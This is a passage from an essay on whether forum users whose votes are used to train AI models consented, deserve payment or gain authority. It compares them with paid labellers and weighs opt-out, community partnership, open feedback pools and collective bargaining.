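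A federal judge in New York took a different view of similar claims in August 2026, in Reddit's suit against the AI search company Perplexity and the scraping company SerpApi. According to Mealey's, in *Judge: Perplexity, SerpApi Must Face Reddit’s AI Scraping Claims* (2026), the judge dismissed the unfair-competition and unjust-enrichment claims because federal copyright law overrode them, but allowed Reddit to proceed with its claim that the companies evaded technical protections.

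None of these rulings settles whether contributors agreed to anything. In Mathur-Ashton's *Data-Scraping Co. Says Reddit Must Face Counterclaims* (2026), a scraping company accused of taking Reddit data argues that the content belongs to Reddit's users and that Reddit restricts access to it unfairly. This argument obviously serves the company's own interests. If Reddit wins its cases, users may get better protection from companies that ignore the site's rules, but Reddit will also be better able to sell the same content itself.

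### Does anyone owe them money?

Reddit already sells access to its discussions. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping*, Google has reportedly paid $60 million a year under a 2024 licence, which the companies were in July 2026 negotiating to renew, and OpenAI also has a licence. Investors had hoped for more such deals, and Reddit's shares fell 21 per cent when it announced none with its next results, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

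One argument against paying voters is that they already benefit, because their votes sort good answers from bad on a forum they use. Critics can answer that voters didn't agree to have their votes sold to companies whose products may draw readers away, as ChatGPT seems to have done to Stack Overflow. Defenders might reply that people who give something away usually have no claim on later profits from it, but it isn't obvious that people who vote to help a community are also giving their votes to the site's owner. The argument against payment is stronger for Pick-a-Pic, whose users got pictures from an app they knew was collecting their choices. Arena's visitors also get something in return, though its early voters could hardly have expected a company to sell evaluations based on community votes.

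Defenders can also argue that voting takes almost no time or effort. A federal judge in California accepted similar reasoning in 2016 when dismissing a suit over reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. The test once showed two words, one to check that the user was human and the other from material that software couldn't read. A woman who had typed such words to open a Gmail account claimed that Google had obtained unpaid work by deception. The judge was not persuaded that a few seconds of typing was a harm that called for compensation, especially as the woman had received a free email account, and held that Google's profit didn't make it one.

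Forum voters would probably have a weaker case, since nobody makes them vote. However, the ruling deals with harm to one person, and the moral complaint is usually about a company's gain from collecting millions of small contributions and keeping all the proceeds. A defender can reply that each person's share would be tiny.

Reddit's accounts give a rough idea of how small each contributor's payment would be. Barchart's *Reddit Could Limit Google’s Access to Its Content* (2026) reports $39 million of "other revenue", which includes data licences, for the first quarter of 2026, when Reddit had 126.8 million daily users. That is about 31 cents per user for the quarter, or $1.23 a year at the same rate. If only one daily user in ten posts or votes, and Reddit passed on all the money, each contributor would get about $12 a year for their posts and votes combined.

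The price of votes alone might be even lower. If the Qwen team's 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs could replace paid comparisons costing about $35,000, each pair was worth about 4.4 cents. If each pair was based on ten votes and the people who wrote the answers got nothing, a vote would be worth less than half a cent, and someone who had cast 500 would earn about $2.20.

Sending people such small sums might cost more than the sums themselves. This is a good argument against paying members individually, but it does little to justify letting the platform keep all the money. A forum could spend a shared payment on moderation or better tools, which its members would notice more than an extra two dollars each.

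### Do votes confer authority?

A developer might claim that training on votes lets the public decide how AI should behave. This assumes that people affected by a system should have a say in its behaviour, that forum votes reflect what those people would say, and that training carries out their decision.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue for feedback from people in different social positions because it is fairer and exposes blind spots that a more uniform group would share. Their argument supports giving a wide range of people a say, but forum voters are an unrepresentative group who may never use the resulting system. A developer can fairly answer that thousands of Reddit users are a broader group than the 40 or so contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, but that doesn't entitle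 those users to decide for everyone else.

The assumption about what votes express is the weakest of the three. People can't authorise a policy without knowing that it is under consideration. Voters in an election know what they are deciding, but someone who upvotes a recipe isn't deciding how cautious a chatbot should be with medical questions. A defender could say that forum voters are more honest because they have no reason to vote strategically, but that only makes their votes better evidence of their tastes.

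Votes also lack discussion. González Barman and colleagues borrow the philosopher Heather Douglas's idea that a group's conclusions can be objective if they come from open discussion among people with different views. A score doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind or answered an objection.

The developer also shapes what a model learns from votes, by picking the forums, filtering the pairs and deciding how much the votes count. Meta changed its chatbot's behaviour just by changing the weight on hearts, and the same ratings can produce different winners under majority rule and under bridging. Every voting system needs such rules, but the rules of public elections are published, and officials can't quietly change them after seeing the result. Developers rarely say how they weighted their users' feedback.

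*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) argues that the organisation that builds an application is responsible for explaining whose preferences it included and how it weighed them. The paper also criticised developers for rarely releasing reward models or testing them rigorously, which hid from outsiders the step at which values enter the system. Some groups have since published reward models, but developers are still responsible for the decisions they make using community votes.

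### The position of paid labellers

Paid labellers have agreed to the work and receive money for it, so the paid pipeline looks better on two of the three questions, consent and payment. But both the agreement and the pay can be poor. In 2018 Hara and colleagues published an analysis of 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They estimated median earnings of about $2 an hour, and only 4 per cent earned more than the American federal minimum wage of $7.25.

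Some labelling is also distressing. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers at the outsourcing company Sama took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling text for OpenAI, including descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. Workers told the magazine that the job had left them psychologically scarred. Their labels were for a filter to detect harmful material, not for comparing chatbot answers, but developers also need labels of this kind for safety training. Forum voters, by contrast, can close the page if they come across such a post.

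Conditions for paid labellers vary widely. OpenAI surveyed some of the labellers who worked on InstructGPT and reported that they generally enjoyed the work and considered the pay fair, though some found the tasks repetitive. They were OpenAI's own contractors, so they may have hesitated to complain. The experts whom labelling companies now hire for difficult questions presumably have more bargaining power than the workers on Mechanical Turk did.

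Few labellers have much say in the result. OpenAI wrote the instructions for InstructGPT and chose its labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers. NVIDIA's filtering kept some of its annotators' honest disagreements from reaching the reward model. A labeller can ask for a clearer instruction but usually can't change its aim.

Replacing labellers with voters would spare some people unpleasant work, but it would also remove their income. It wouldn't by itself give anyone more influence over the model.

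### Letting people opt out

BigCode, an open project to train language models on code, let programmers ask for their code to be left out of future versions of its dataset. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes a tool called Am I in The Stack that programmers could use to check whether the dataset included their code. The team also asked people why they wanted to withdraw their code, and learned some of their objections.

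Opting out has limits, because removing code from the next version of a dataset doesn't change models already trained on an earlier one. The BigCode team acknowledged that consent mechanisms for data on this scale needed more work. Votes are harder to remove than code, because public Reddit archives contain only totals and nobody outside the company could identify one person's votes. People who opt out are also unlikely to be a random sample, so removing their votes could make the rest less representative.

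### Partnership with communities

Zent and colleagues want researchers to treat online communities as partners instead of sources of data. Researchers would begin with the rules and guides that a community has already written, so that members don't have to explain the basics. Members would then discuss the model's outputs in the places where they normally settle disputes. Anything members learned would go into their own guides as well as the model.

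One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a moderation model for a mental health support group whose members can't agree on which topics are harmful. After a discussion, they decide instead to attach a warning to posts about past struggles and immediately remove posts that encourage harmful behaviour now. The researchers then add a model to tell the two kinds of post apart. They would be unlikely to discover such a rule from scores on old posts, because members arrived at it by arguing.

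This proposal deals with authority more directly than the others, since members help to decide what the model is for. But discussions can favour organisers and frequent posters over people who mostly read. Zent and colleagues accept this and don't claim to remove bias within a community. They accept too that open discussions can attract saboteurs, that some communities are unsuitable, and that any community must be free to refuse. Before they began the paper, they asked r/changemyview's moderators to review their plans.

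Another objection is that partnership could become an excuse not to pay people. Zent and colleagues largely agree, saying that participation is work and that researchers should pay for it when appropriate. They also recommend compensating the community as a whole by helping to improve its shared resources. A developer who follows this advice loses much of the appeal of community feedback, because discussions take time and can't produce millions of labels.

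It is also unclear how a general-purpose chatbot could combine the results. One community might produce written principles and another a collection of examples, and the two might conflict. Zent and colleagues leave this problem open. For now, their approach is better suited to a model for one community than to a model for everyone.

### An open pool of feedback

In *The future of open human feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2025) complain that leading AI laboratories collect most human feedback and keep it private. They propose a shared pool that anyone can use, drawing on the experience of open-source software, citizen science and peer production. Their main idea is a feedback loop between specialised models and their users. Nurses, for example, might correct a nursing model and get a better model in return, and their feedback would also go into the shared pool.

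This would make consent and payment in kind clearer, because people would know what their feedback was for and would benefit from it directly. Some of the tools for this already exist. ShareLM, a browser plug-in that Don-Yehiya and two colleagues presented in 2024, lets people rate and donate their chatbot conversations. They can delete any they want to keep private before the data leaves their computer.

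Volunteers may still lose interest, as OpenAssistant's did, and feedback on old models becomes less useful as new ones appear. The loop is meant to help with both problems by giving people a reason to return. It doesn't stop the largest companies from combining a pool that is open to everyone with their private data and giving nothing back. A licence could require them to share their improvements, but outsiders would struggle to prove that a company had trained on the pool. Open data also doesn't settle who decides how a model should behave, since each developer would still choose what to take from the pool.

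### Payment and collective bargaining

In a 2018 paper, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argued that people should be able to earn money from the data they produce, and that they would need something like a union to negotiate with technology companies. A union could seek conditions on how the data is used and a shared payment, which would avoid the cost of sending millions of people a few cents each.

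Paying for each vote could make the votes less reliable. People would have a reason to vote quickly on things they hadn't read, or to run programs that voted for them, and the developer would then have paid labellers with no instructions. Paying the community an amount that didn't depend on the number of votes would largely avoid this. Someone would then have to decide who represents the community, and its moderators may not be the right people, since members don't usually elect them.

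Charging for access may also harm people who are not party to the deal. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) objects to companies restricting access to the open web and charging for it. A university team building a dataset like SHP cannot afford $60 million a year, as Google can. A union could offer researchers free access and charge only commercial developers, although university datasets often end up in commercial products.

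Contributors have some bargaining power when they organise. In June 2023, many of Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators went on strike over a policy that limited their ability to remove posts they suspected were written by AI. They returned in August after the company agreed to change the policy and made commitments about public access to the site's data. Reddit's moderators had less success that summer. They closed thousands of subreddits in protest at new charges for access to the site's data, but the company kept the charges and most of the subreddits reopened.

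In 2019, Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated "data strikes", in which users withhold the data that recommendation systems learn from, and concluded that such strikes could be effective. These users have leverage because recommendation systems need fresh data about them. Forum voters have less leverage because they can withhold only future votes, and developers already have copies of the old ones.
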